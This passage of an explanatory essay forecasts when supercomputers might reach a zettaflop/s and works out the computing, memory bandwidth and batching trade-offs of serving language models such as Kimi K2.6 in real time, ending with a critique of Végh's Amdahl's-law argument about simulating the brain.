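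Simon won, but growth had slowed less than the argument suggested. China's Tianhe-1A led the list in November 2010 with 2.57 petaflop/s. Between that machine and Frontier, the top speed grew 1.69-fold a year, not far below the earlier 1.8-fold. Growth slowed more sharply after the first exaflop/s machine.

Much of the remaining delay was due to money. Dongarra told VR World (2015) that exascale technology would be ready around 2020, but he gave 2022 as the date because the United States would not have the money in place until then. He was right, though he was forecasting only seven years ahead, less far than the early forecasts. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) recounts that the American programme to build the machines started only in 2016. Each of the first three machines cost about $600 million, three times the 2010 planning limit, in addition to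 a projected $1.8 billion for the software and research project. Reed and colleagues link the rising cost to the slowdown of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and to the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors had also needed proportionally less power.

### Dates for the first zettascale machine

The published dates for a zettaflop/s at FP64 range from 2027 to 2035, and they come from very different kinds of reasoning.

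Intel gave the earliest date for zettascale, announcing in October 2021 a goal of reaching it by 2027. Raja Koduri, who then ran its graphics and accelerated computing business, broke the increase of roughly 500-fold over Intel's planned Aurora machine into separate gains: 16-fold from chip architecture, 5-fold from manufacturing, 3-fold from moving data more efficiently and 2-fold from power and cooling. These gains multiply to 480, so a shortfall in any one of them delays the whole machine. With a year left, the leading supercomputer is 455 times too slow on HPL. Like DARPA's 2015 date, Intel's was an engineering goal, and it required growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

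A group at China's National University of Defense Technology predicted in 2018 that the first zettascale system would appear in 2035. Its proposed design has 100,000 nodes (the separate computers that make up the system), each running at 10 petaflop/s, and would do 10 teraflop/s per watt. In February 2023, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, projected about the same year by extending trends in which the top machine's speed doubled every 1.2 years and energy efficiency doubled every 2.2 years. Her machine would use roughly five times as much electricity as the Chinese design.

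When the Chinese group chose 2035 as the date for a zettaflop/s machine, meeting it required slower growth than the long-run average. Summit, the fastest machine of 2018, had a peak of 200 petaflop/s, so reaching a zettaflop/s in 17 years required growth of 1.65-fold a year. Growth has since been slower than that. From LineShine's peak of 2.736 exaflop/s, reaching a zettaflop/s by the end of 2035 now requires about 1.9-fold a year, close to the rate required by the missed target of exascale by 2018. Unless growth recovers soon, 2035 is probably too early.

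A company that tried to reach a peak of one zettaflop/s at FP64 sooner by buying AI chips would need about 417,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, or 30 million chips.

### Choosing the data

The formula for the forecast error assumes that the forecaster has picked the right series and that the series has the same drift throughout. For supercomputers, these choices can shift the projected date more than the random shocks do. The rows below differ only in their first year. All of them use the HPL score of the No. 1 machine and end with LineShine in June 2026.

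| Start of the data | Growth per year to June 2026 | Date of one zettaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.70× | 2038 |
| November 2010 | 1.54× | 2041 |
| June 2021 | 1.38× | 2046 |
| June 2022 | 1.19× | 2062 |

Starting the trend window in 2022 instead of 2021 postpones the projected date by 16 years. Frontier was 2.5 times as fast as Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer a year earlier, so a window that starts in 2022 excludes the largest jump of the period.

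Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the history behind each forecast from 4 years to 16, roughly as expected if the underlying rate of progress is stable. The trend did sometimes change in their data, but the changes were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts on average. On that evidence, a forecaster would use all the data since 1993 and expect a zettaflop/s before 2040.

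The argument for a shorter window is that the causes of the growth have changed. Kogge and Resnick describe a break around 2004. Until then, much of the growth came from processors running more cycles per second, while falling voltages kept power use in check. When the voltage stopped falling, processor speeds levelled off and designers turned to adding cores, with the number per chip rising about 1.3-fold a year. The speed of the top ten machines grew about 1.8-fold a year throughout, so the break doesn't show in total speed. But the new source of growth needed ever more hardware, which costs money and uses power. If buyers can no longer keep adding hardware at the old rate, a trend line that includes the 1990s extends conditions that have ended.

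Recent growth rates make 2038, the date projected from the long-run trend, look optimistic for the machines on the TOP500, but they are too uncertain to give a precise alternative. A reasonable forecast could range from the late 2030s to the 2060s.

The choice of benchmark widens the range of dates further. The best score on the low-precision HPL-MxP has grown 1.53-fold a year and would reach a zettaflop/s in 2036 at that rate. On the memory-bound HPCG, where the best score has grown 1.07-fold a year, reaching a zettaflop/s would take about 160 years. The HPCG figure is not a reliable forecast, since a single machine with much faster memory would change the growth rate.

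## How much computing does one running AI model need each second?

The crossing formula needs a value for R, the speed an application requires. The zettaflop/s used to illustrate it was only a round number. For a language model, R depends on how many weights the model has, how many of them each token uses, and how long the conversation is. Most leading developers keep these numbers secret, but several Chinese companies publish theirs, so anyone can calculate R for a real model.

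Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this for Kimi K2.6, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI calculated the hardware's theoretical performance, then corrected the result using measurements.

### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. The tokens pass through a series of layers (61 in K2.6), and at each layer the model calculates a list of numbers for every token and stores it in memory. The model uses these stored numbers, called the KV cache, for attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token it writes.

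During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, in order, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the chips read the weights and the stored context from memory, calculate one token, and add that token's data to the stored context. A 1,000-token answer therefore requires reading the weights 1,000 times.

Serving one user at a time would waste most of that reading, so operators group requests into a batch. Each decode step then produces one token for every user in the batch from a single reading of the weights. Each user has a different stored context, so the amount of context read grows with the batch.

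### Counting operations

Each weight that a token uses requires one multiplication and one addition. K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few for each token. In nearly every layer, each token uses 8 of 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) puts the original version's active weights at 32.6 billion out of 1.04 trillion, which works out to about 65 billion operations per token. K2.6 has the same layout, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm.

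Attention adds to this. Each layer of K2.6 has 64 attention heads, which compare tokens independently of one another. For every token in the context, each head multiplies and adds 128 pairs of numbers to judge how relevant that token is, and 128 more to collect information from it. During prefill, attention therefore costs each token

2 × (128 + 128) × 64 heads × 61 layers × context length

operations. This is 16 billion with 8,000 tokens of context and 256 billion with 128,000. The weights account for most of the arithmetic in a short conversation, and attention for most of it in a long one.

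Bai and colleagues gave their model 64 heads instead of the 128 in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model of similar design, because doubling the heads would raise the arithmetic needed for inference by 83 percent at 128,000 tokens. The formula above independently gives a similar figure, 80 percent.

### Counting bytes

One trillion weights at 4 bits each fill 500 GB. The true figure is somewhat higher because the published files keep attention and a few other parts at higher precision. A single token needs only about 16 GB of these weights, but users in a large batch need different experts. If the choices were independent, 100 users would need about 88 percent of the experts. Epoch AI therefore counts all 500 GB at every decode step.

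K2.6 compresses its stored context, keeping about 512 numbers per token in each layer instead of the 16,384 that its 64 heads would normally keep. At one byte per number, that makes 31 kilobytes per token across all layers. While the model writes a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt, the conversation averages 8,500 tokens, so its stored context takes up an average of 265 MB.

With this compression, attention takes three to four times as much arithmetic during decode, because each head works directly on the compressed list and handles 512 numbers instead of 128. Moonshot accepts the extra arithmetic in exchange for reading about 32 times less data.

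The time for a step is then roughly

the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Epoch AI takes the larger of the two instead of their sum because the chips can load the next layer's weights while they calculate the current layer.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

The rack in the example, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, can read 576 terabytes per second from its 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. For 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic, NVIDIA rates it at 1,440 petaflop/s if it can skip multiplications by zero and 720 petaflop/s, the dense rating, if it can't. The dense rating matches the 10 petaflop/s per chip in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, and Epoch AI uses it for the weights. Attention runs at 8 bits, where the rack is half as fast.

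Reading 500 GB at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.87 milliseconds (ms). Reading each user's 265 MB of context adds about 0.5 microseconds per step. The table gives the totals for a batch of B users, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 ms × B | 0.9 ms + 0.0005 ms × B |
| Decode (1,000 steps) | 0.3 to 0.5 ms × B | 868 ms + 0.5 ms × B |

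Arithmetic limits prefill because one reading of the weights serves 8,000 tokens of every prompt. With ten users, the chips spend 10 ms calculating and less than 1 ms moving data. In decode, one reading serves one token per user, so the same ten users need 873 ms of data movement and at most 5 ms of arithmetic. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time during decode. The calculation overstates how much weight data must be read for a batch this small, because ten users don't need every expert, but memory would still be the limit.

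### Where a larger batch stops paying

Operators use the idle circuits to start on the next batch's prompts while the current batch decodes. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of two totals, all the arithmetic or all the data movement:

cycle time = the larger of 1.5 ms × B and 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B

The time for the weights and the time for the arithmetic are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, adding a user barely lengthens the cycle, because the weights take 869 ms however many users share them. Above it, the arithmetic takes longer than the weights, and the cycle lengthens in proportion to the number of users.

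| Users in the batch | Cycle time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | 333 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 667,000 | 35 |

The figure of 870 users is uncertain. Epoch AI's text gives 0.3 ms of decode arithmetic per user, as do the formulas, but the cycle calculation uses 0.5 ms. With 0.3 ms, adding users to the batch would stop helping at nearly 1,100.

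Longer prompts sharply lower the limit because the attention part of prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI finds that adding users to the batch stops helping at 130, while the simple formulas give about 175. The difference probably arises because Epoch AI's full calculation lets only the non-attention part of prompt processing share a decode step cleanly, a restriction that matters more as prompts get longer.

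Prefill and decode also interfere with each other in practice. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark of coding agents, describes a change to one serving program that forces it to run some decode steps between prefills. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the change raised output by 141 percent and nearly eliminated the longest pauses between tokens, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

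### Paper speed and measured speed

The calculation so far assumes perfect hardware and software. To correct it, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that times models on real machines. It took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6, on NVIDIA chips, and fitted three corrections so that the predicted times to the first token and between later tokens came as close as possible to the measured ones. The best fit was

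- 65 percent of the rated arithmetic speed,
- 30 percent of the rated memory bandwidth, and
- a fixed delay of 5 ms at every decode step.

The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also absorbs the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas ignore.

These corrections affect small batches far more than large ones. Without them, a step for 100 users takes 0.92 ms. At 30 percent of the bandwidth it takes 3.1 ms, and the fixed delay brings it to 8.1 ms, so each user gets about 124 tokens per second instead of 1,090. In a very large batch, where arithmetic is the limit, the rack loses only 35 percent of its speed. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the uncorrected model overestimated the speeds measured in benchmarks fivefold on average, but by less at higher throughput.

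The corrections lower Epoch AI's estimate for the whole rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Both figures include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large one to check. The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the fastest benchmark runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. A later test suggests that an error of about a factor of two is realistic. According to the news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), when Epoch AI tested a newer version of its method on Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, a GB300 (the successor to the GB200) delivered about half the calculated throughput.

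### One user at 35 tokens per second

Epoch AI assumes that a user expects at least 35 tokens per second, which leaves 28.6 ms per token. At 65 billion operations per token, the weights require

65 × 10^9 × 35 ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

or 2.3 teraflop/s at FP4. The rack's rating of 720 petaflop/s is about 316,000 times as high. Attention over an 8,500-token conversation adds about 2.4 teraflop/s at FP8, so the user needs less than 5 teraflop/s in all.

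At the growth rate of the 1990s, the fastest supercomputer would have passed 2.3 teraflop/s before 2000, even at FP64. The memory requirements are harder to meet than the arithmetic. One of today's chips is rated at 4,400 times the arithmetic the weights need, but its 186 GB of fast memory could not hold the model's 500 GB of weights. For one user at 35 tokens per second, the chips also have to read at least 570 GB of active weights every second.

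The rack can't serve 316,000 people either. At 400,000 tokens per second, it could serve about 11,400 users at 35 tokens per second each, 28 times fewer. Most of the difference comes from extra computation. For every token of the answer, the rack also has to process eight tokens of prompt and do the attention arithmetic, which together raise the computation per output token to about 17 times the amount estimated from the weights alone. The rack's 65 percent arithmetic efficiency accounts for most of the rest.

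A forecaster who multiplies the active weights by two and by the output speed will therefore get a figure that is more than an order of magnitude too low for a typical request. The simple product is still useful for comparing models:

| Model | Total weights | Active weights per token | One user at 35 tokens per second, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 2.6 teraflop/s |
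| Kimi K2 and K2.6 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 2.3 teraflop/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.4 teraflop/s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 7.3 teraflop/s |

The last row uses the weights given in *Kimi K3* (2026). Total weights rose about fourfold from the first model to the last, while active weights rose less than threefold. A developer might want this because, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, adding more experts kept lowering the model's error even with the number of active weights fixed. A model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much training arithmetic to reach the same error as a model that used one in 48. Extra experts need more memory and bandwidth but hardly any more arithmetic, so adding them raises the memory requirement faster than the FLOP/s requirement. At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights would take 2.4 ms to read on the same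 rack, compared with 0.87 ms for K2.6.

### Agents with long histories

A coding agent works through a task in dozens or hundreds of turns, and in each turn it sends the model the whole history again plus a little new material. Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 such sessions at their own company and replayed them on different machines. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, half the prompts had more than 88,000 tokens, and the median answer had 413 tokens.

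At 98 billion operations per token, prefill of an 88,000-token prompt from scratch takes 8.6 × 10^15 operations for the weights alone. But the stored context of earlier turns can remain in memory, and Quilici and colleagues report that the system can reuse more than 95 percent of it. That leaves about 4,400 tokens to process, which takes one-twentieth of the arithmetic.

This reuse works only while the history fits in memory. Quilici and colleagues compared two NVIDIA systems, one with 50 percent more fast memory per chip than the other. The system with more memory, serving 384 agents at once, read 91 percent of the reusable context from fast memory. The other, serving 196, read 73 percent from fast memory and almost 20 percent from slower memory. Context held in neither memory has to go through prefill again.

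Decode also gets harder as conversations get longer. For a K2.6 conversation of 262,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, each step reads 8.2 GB of stored context per user. At 35 tokens per second, the fixed 5 ms delay leaves 23.6 ms of each step for reading, and at 30 percent efficiency the rack can read about 4.1 terabytes in that time. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes of that, which leaves enough for about 440 users. With 8,000-token prompts, the same rack could serve 11,400. Memory bandwidth accounts for nearly all of this difference, so a higher arithmetic rating would not help.

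Epoch AI now rates chips for these long conversations, using an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s, and it assumes 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones per request. On this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, an NVIDIA chip of the previous generation, although the GB300's lead in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller.

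### Other real-time applications

The same calculation gives a first estimate for applications with other deadlines. The table lists measured times, figures calculated from a published design, and figures based on an assumed model separately. The calculated and assumed figures are the amount of computation one user needs, before any allowance for efficiency.

| Application | Deadline | Computing need | Basis |
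|---|---|---|---|
| Written chat, Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token prompt | 29 ms per token | 4.7 teraflop/s while writing | Calculated |
| Spoken dialogue, Kimi K2.6, 8,000-token conversation | 200 ms to the first word | 3.3 petaflop/s with no stored context; 41 teraflop/s if only the last 100 tokens are new | Calculated |
| Coding agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 88,000-token prompt, 95 percent stored | 200 ms to 5 s to the first token | 2.2 petaflop/s to 86 teraflop/s (weights only) | Calculated |
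| Automated driving, Alpamayo 1.5 | 50 ms per decision | About three times the speed of one high-end graphics chip | Measured at 151 ms |
| Robot control by a vision-language-action model | 50 ms per command | 0.4 petaflop/s | Assumed model |
| Interactive generated video | 42 ms per frame | 1.9 petaflop/s | Assumed model |
| Any of these on a closed leading model | As above | Unknown | Not disclosed |

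For spoken dialogue, the table gives the language model the whole 200 ms, although the other steps of a voice system use part of that time. With only 50 ms, the model would need four times as much computing per second. The coding-agent deadlines come from Quilici and colleagues, who expect most production systems to stay within that range for 90 percent of requests and consider anything beyond 5 to 10 seconds to be on the edge of interactive use.

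The driving figure is calculated from the delay that Li and colleagues measured after they had optimised the software. The robot and video figures are only estimates of the computing a model of plausible size would need to meet a deadline. The robot row assumes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. The model has 10 billion weights, the size of Alpamayo 1.5, all of them active, and processes 1,000 new image tokens for each of 20 commands per second. The video row assumes the same number of weights, 24 frames per second, 1,000 tokens per frame and four passes through the model to refine each frame. One GB200 chip, rated at 2.5 petaflop/s for dense FP16, would easily meet the robot's need. At 65 percent efficiency it would deliver 1.6 petaflop/s, too little for the video. Doubling the tokens per frame or the number of passes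 would double the computing the video needs.

Batching helps these applications less than it helps chat. A car or robot that carries its own computer has a batch size of one, so each read of the model's weights serves only one request.

The leading closed models are the largest gap in the table because their developers don't publish the weights or the design, so outsiders infer the sizes from other evidence. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe have a similar number of weights. Epoch AI reasons from prices. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for K2.6. If OpenAI keeps half the price as profit and Moonshot sells near cost, as Epoch AI guesses, a GPT-5.5 token takes nearly four times as much hardware time as a K2.6 token. Both profit assumptions are unverified, and an error in either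 would change the estimate in proportion.

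## Why does a bigger machine not always answer faster?

Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can generate 400,000 tokens per second, shared among about 11,400 users. The rack could not generate tokens that fast for a single user, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Adding racks raises the total in proportion but speeds up each answer much less.

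### Amdahl's law

Dividing a job among processors shortens only the part of the job that they can work on at the same time. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the remaining part limits the speed of the whole job, however many processors there are. Suppose one processor spends a fraction p of its running time on work that others could share, and n processors divide that work evenly. The job then runs faster by a factor of

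S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). A program that is 95 percent shareable can never run more than 20 times faster than it does on one processor.

One decode step of Kimi K2.6 takes about 7.9 ms on a rack, based on the efficiencies that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs. Reading the weights takes 2.9 ms, and the other 5 ms is a fixed delay. Several racks can divide the reading but not the delay, so p is 2.9/7.9, or 0.37, and the maximum speedup is 1.58. The table assumes that the racks divide the reading perfectly and lose no time communicating with one another. Its last column assumes that better software cuts the fixed delay to 1 ms.

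| Racks | Time per step | Steps per second | Steps per second with a 1 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 ms | 127 | 256 |
| 4 | 5.7 ms | 175 | 580 |
| 10 | 5.3 ms | 189 | 775 |
| No limit | 5 ms | 200 | 1,000 |

Four racks run each step only 1.38 times faster than one rack. With a 1 ms delay, they would run it 2.3 times faster, so cutting the delay also makes extra hardware more useful.

The 5 ms reflects the software in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, not a physical limit. It includes communication between chips, the time to launch each piece of work, and the effect of uneven loads on the experts. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) examines how much of this delay software can remove. A server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips can read memory fast enough to write about 3,000 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, at 4-bit precision,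 but the best result with conventional software was 256 tokens per second.

Conventional software runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, and the chip spends time setting up and closing down each one. A newer engine, TileRT, compiles the whole decode stage into one program that stays on the chips. At 8 bits, it reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s, about a third of what their memory bandwidth would allow. That is 2 ms per token, although a step could take longer if it produced several tokens.

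TileRT is faster for a single user, but it serves only one request at a time on each eight-chip server, and engineers have to adapt it to each new model. With 8,000-token prompts, it gave its user 340 tokens per second and processed 160 tokens per second per chip, counting prompts and answers. A conventional GB300 system serving 12 requests gave each user 154 tokens per second but processed 240 per chip.

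### Strong and weak scaling

Amdahl's law describes strong scaling, in which the problem stays the same size while the number of processors grows. In weak scaling, the problem grows with the machine, so each processor keeps the same amount of work. If the parallel machine spends a fraction f of its running time on work that it can't share, it gets through

f + (1 − f) × n

times as much work as one processor would in the same time. This is Gustafson's law. With 1,000 processors and f at 5 percent, the machine does 950 times as much work. Amdahl's formula with p at 95 percent gives a speedup of only 19.6. The two results don't contradict each other, because f is a share of the parallel machine's running time, while 1 − p is a share of the time one processor would need for the whole job.

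Supercomputer rankings reward weak scaling, because entrants choose how many equations to solve in the HPL test and solve more of them on larger machines. LineShine's run lasted about four and a half hours, so a few seconds of coordination hardly affected its score.

A real-time user needs strong scaling, because the work of generating the next token in a conversation stays the same size when the operator buys more racks. If four racks each hold a separate copy of Kimi K2.6, they can serve four times as many users as one rack at the same 127 steps per second. If all four work on the same batch, they run at 175 steps per second but serve no more users than one rack.

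### Many users or fast answers

Operators can also make answers faster by putting fewer users in each batch, but this reduces output per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* gives measurements from the company's public InferenceX benchmark in May 2026. The runs used 1,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers on GB200 chips. Output per chip includes the prompt tokens.

| Requests in progress | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each chip | Cost per million tokens |
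|---|---|---|---|
| 16,130 | 18 | 14,659 | $0.04 |
| 2,253 | 91 | 7,698 | $0.08 |
| 180 | 164 | 1,149 | $0.53 |
| 4 | 286 | 61 | $10.12 |

Increasing the speed of each answer fivefold, from 18 to 91 tokens per second, cuts output per chip by about half. Increasing it only about threefold more, to 286 tokens per second, cuts output per chip by a further factor of 127. In the fastest run, 36 chips served four requests.

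AI companies already let customers pay more for faster output. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran about 2.5 times as fast for roughly 6 to 12 times the price. They argue that smaller batches on the same chips are enough to explain this. On B200 chips, speeding up DeepSeek R1 from 50 to 125 tokens per second raised the cost of a million output tokens about sevenfold, from $0.56 to about $4.

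The higher price can still save money if something expensive would sit idle until the answer arrives. Patel and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs its work on a $3.3 million rack. If the agent is 2.5 times slower, it needs 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work, which adds almost $5 million. This assumes the rack sits idle while the model is writing.

### Faster links between chips

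In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts are spread over many chips, and each token must travel to its experts and back in nearly every layer. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 exchanges between chips per step. A GB200 rack links all 72 of its chips at 900 gigabytes per second each, while a B200 server links only eight at that speed. In the SemiAnalysis test, traffic between B200 servers ran at 50 gigabytes per second per chip.

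The faster links helped most at medium speeds. At 125 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack produced 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as the B200 servers. Its lead was only 15 percent at 25 tokens per second, and at 250 the B200 servers were slightly ahead. The B200 servers also reached a higher top speed per user, 309 tokens per second against the rack's 286. Each GB200 chip costs about 13 percent more per hour, so the rack is worth the extra money at medium speeds but not at the highest speeds.

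NVIDIA explains this by dividing a transfer between chips into two steps. The chips first agree on a link and synchronise, then move the data. Faster links shorten the second step, which takes most of the time when a large batch sends a lot of data. With only a few users, the messages are tiny and most of the time goes on the first step. On both systems, the fastest runs used only eight chips to decode for each copy of the model, even though the rack could have linked more at full speed.

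### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding spreads each step's fixed delay over several tokens. A small model drafts the tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, accepts those before the first one it rejects, and adds one of its own. In principle, the answers have the same probabilities as they would without drafting.

In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With three tokens drafted per step, a 70-billion-weight Llama model accepted 75 percent of them on school mathematics problems. Each step yielded an average of 3 × 0.75 + 1 = 3.25 tokens. If a system limited to 200 steps per second averaged the same number, it could write 650 tokens per second.

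Drafting also takes time. One pass of the draft model took about 12.5 percent as long as one pass of the large model, so three drafts and a check take about 1.4 times as long as an ordinary step. The net gain is about 2.4-fold, before other overheads. For an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, slightly more of the drafts were accepted (81 percent), but each draft pass took an estimated 37.5 percent as long as a pass of the main model. The same calculation gives a gain of only 1.6-fold.

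Speculative decoding also helps less as more users share the chips, because checking tokens that the model then rejects uses computing capacity that a large batch needs for other users. Liu and colleagues found that one method sped up an 8-billion-weight model by a factor of 1.73 with one user and 1.21 with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a sharper drop for a coding agent running on a model of the same size. Speculative decoding was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding with one request, but slower with more than 32 requests in a batch.

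Large mixture-of-experts models should keep benefiting from speculative decoding at larger batch sizes, because memory bandwidth limits them up to much larger batches. Epoch AI assumes that speculative decoding triples decode output but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. The largest savings come at high speeds. Patel and colleagues found that serving DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second per user cost $2.35 per million tokens without speculative decoding and $0.11 with it. Without it, an operator can reach that speed only with very small batches.

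Newer methods use extra chips to increase speed further. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) prepares the next drafts while the large model is still checking the current ones. It was almost five times as fast as ordinary decoding on average and 30 percent faster than the best existing speculative methods, with the largest gains at small batch sizes.

### Memory on the chip

Most AI chips keep a model's weights in separate memory stacks beside the processor. Some companies put the weights in memory built into the processor, which is far faster but holds much less. Cerebras makes chips that each take up most of a silicon wafer, and its newest has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second (Cerebras, 2026). That is 75 times the memory bandwidth of an entire GB200 rack.

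In May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). That was 6.7 times as fast as the fastest cloud service using graphics chips and 23 times as fast as the median one. At that speed a token takes about 1 ms, so even if each step produced three tokens, a step would take about 3 ms, less than Epoch AI's 5 ms delay alone.

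The drawback is limited memory. The 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 would need at least 12 wafers, or four of the company's new three-wafer CS-4 systems. Those 12 wafers would have 28 GB left for stored context, enough for about 100 conversations of 8,500 tokens but only three of 262,000 tokens. One GB200 rack has about 25 times as much fast memory as all 12 wafers together.

Adding on-chip memory is difficult because the wafer is full and its size is fixed. Cerebras plans to stack memory on top of the wafer, but only two generations from now, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, large models have to run across many wafers. The CS-4 links them directly, with delays as low as 2 microseconds, so passing a token through 12 wafers would add only about 22 microseconds. Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* reports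 that direct links leave fewer ways to reroute traffic after a failure, and that customers can't connect other companies' chips to them.

NVIDIA sells a similar product, the Groq 3 LPX. Each rack has 256 chips with 500 MB of on-chip memory each, 128 GB in all. Its compiler schedules every transfer between chips to the clock cycle before the model runs, which removes most of the coordination that slows small messages. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-weight model, with 100,000 tokens of context, and 3,382 with 10,000. Gemma 4 is small, however. Kimi K2.6 would need at least four racks, or 1,024 chips, for its weights alone.

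An operator who buys specialised chips also has to guess how many customers will pay for speed. Buying too many leaves some idle, and buying too few means turning away the best-paying customers. Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary graphics chips have an advantage here, because their owner can switch them between fast and cheap service by changing the software. They still expect on-chip memory to be the better choice where speed matters more than price, since software can't raise a graphics chip's memory bandwidth.

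### Végh's argument about the brain

In *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* (2019), János Végh used Amdahl's law to argue that simulators built from conventional processors "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", least of all in real time.

A brain simulator advances in steps of simulated time, commonly 1 ms. In each step the processors update their neurons and exchange spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal one another. Végh treats this step as a clock signal for the whole machine, a million times longer than a processor's clock cycle of about a nanosecond. For a 10-second run, he estimates that the share of time the processors can't divide among themselves is one part in 10,000. By the formula 1/(1 − p), where p is the share they can divide, the machine could be at most 10,000 times as fast as one processor, even if it had millions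 of processors.

Végh identifies a second source of delay in context switching, or the time a processor needs to put down one task and take up another. He estimates that each switch takes about 20,000 clock cycles and that switching takes up about 10 percent of a simulation's running time on a general-purpose supercomputer. For SpiNNaker, a British machine designed to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time, he estimates that switching among 1,000 neurons on each core would take ten times as many cycles as a 1 ms step allows. As evidence, he cites a 2018 test in which SpiNNaker, running a model of a small patch of cortex, had to run about 20 times slower than real time to match the accuracy of the simulation program NEST.

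The weakest premise concerns the step. All the processors work during a step, and the only time they can't divide among themselves is the time they spend coordinating at its end. The length of a step in simulated time also doesn't determine how long it takes to compute. If every 1 ms step took exactly 1 ms to compute, the simulation would run in real time, which Végh says is impossible.

Végh also puts the wrong fraction into Amdahl's law. The law's 1 − p is a share of the time one processor would need for the whole job, but Végh divides by the parallel machine's running time. Gustafson's formula is the right one for a share measured that way. If the share is one part in 10,000, a million processors would do the work of 999,900 by Gustafson's formula, while Végh's method gives fewer than 10,000.

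Context switching doesn't limit the number of processors either. Each processor does its own switching at the same time as the others, so if switching takes 10 percent of the time, each does 10 percent less work. If the switching couldn't be divided among processors, no simulation could run more than ten times faster than on a single processor. A program can also update thousands of neurons in one loop, without switching between them. Végh accepts that better handling of threads, the separate streams of work on a processor, can improve performance considerably.

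One of his forecasts has already failed. He expected performance on applications like HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory and communication, to stay below 0.01 exaflop/s even on a future machine with about a billion processors, but Fugaku had reached 0.016 exaflop/s by June 2021. His prediction that nobody would deliver a zettaflop/s machine for science remains untested.

Part of the argument holds. Running a brain in real time is a strong-scaling problem because the number of neurons is fixed, and coordination has to fit inside every step. But Végh's own figures suggest the distances are manageable. A signal takes about a microsecond to cross 100 metres of cable and return, and network hardware adds a few hundred nanoseconds, so a 1 ms step has room for several hundred round trips and a 0.1 ms step for a tenth as many. Later simulations of the same patch of cortex have run faster than real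 time on conventional processors, but a whole brain would have to exchange far more spikes within the same few hundred round trips.

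## How much computing power would match a human brain?

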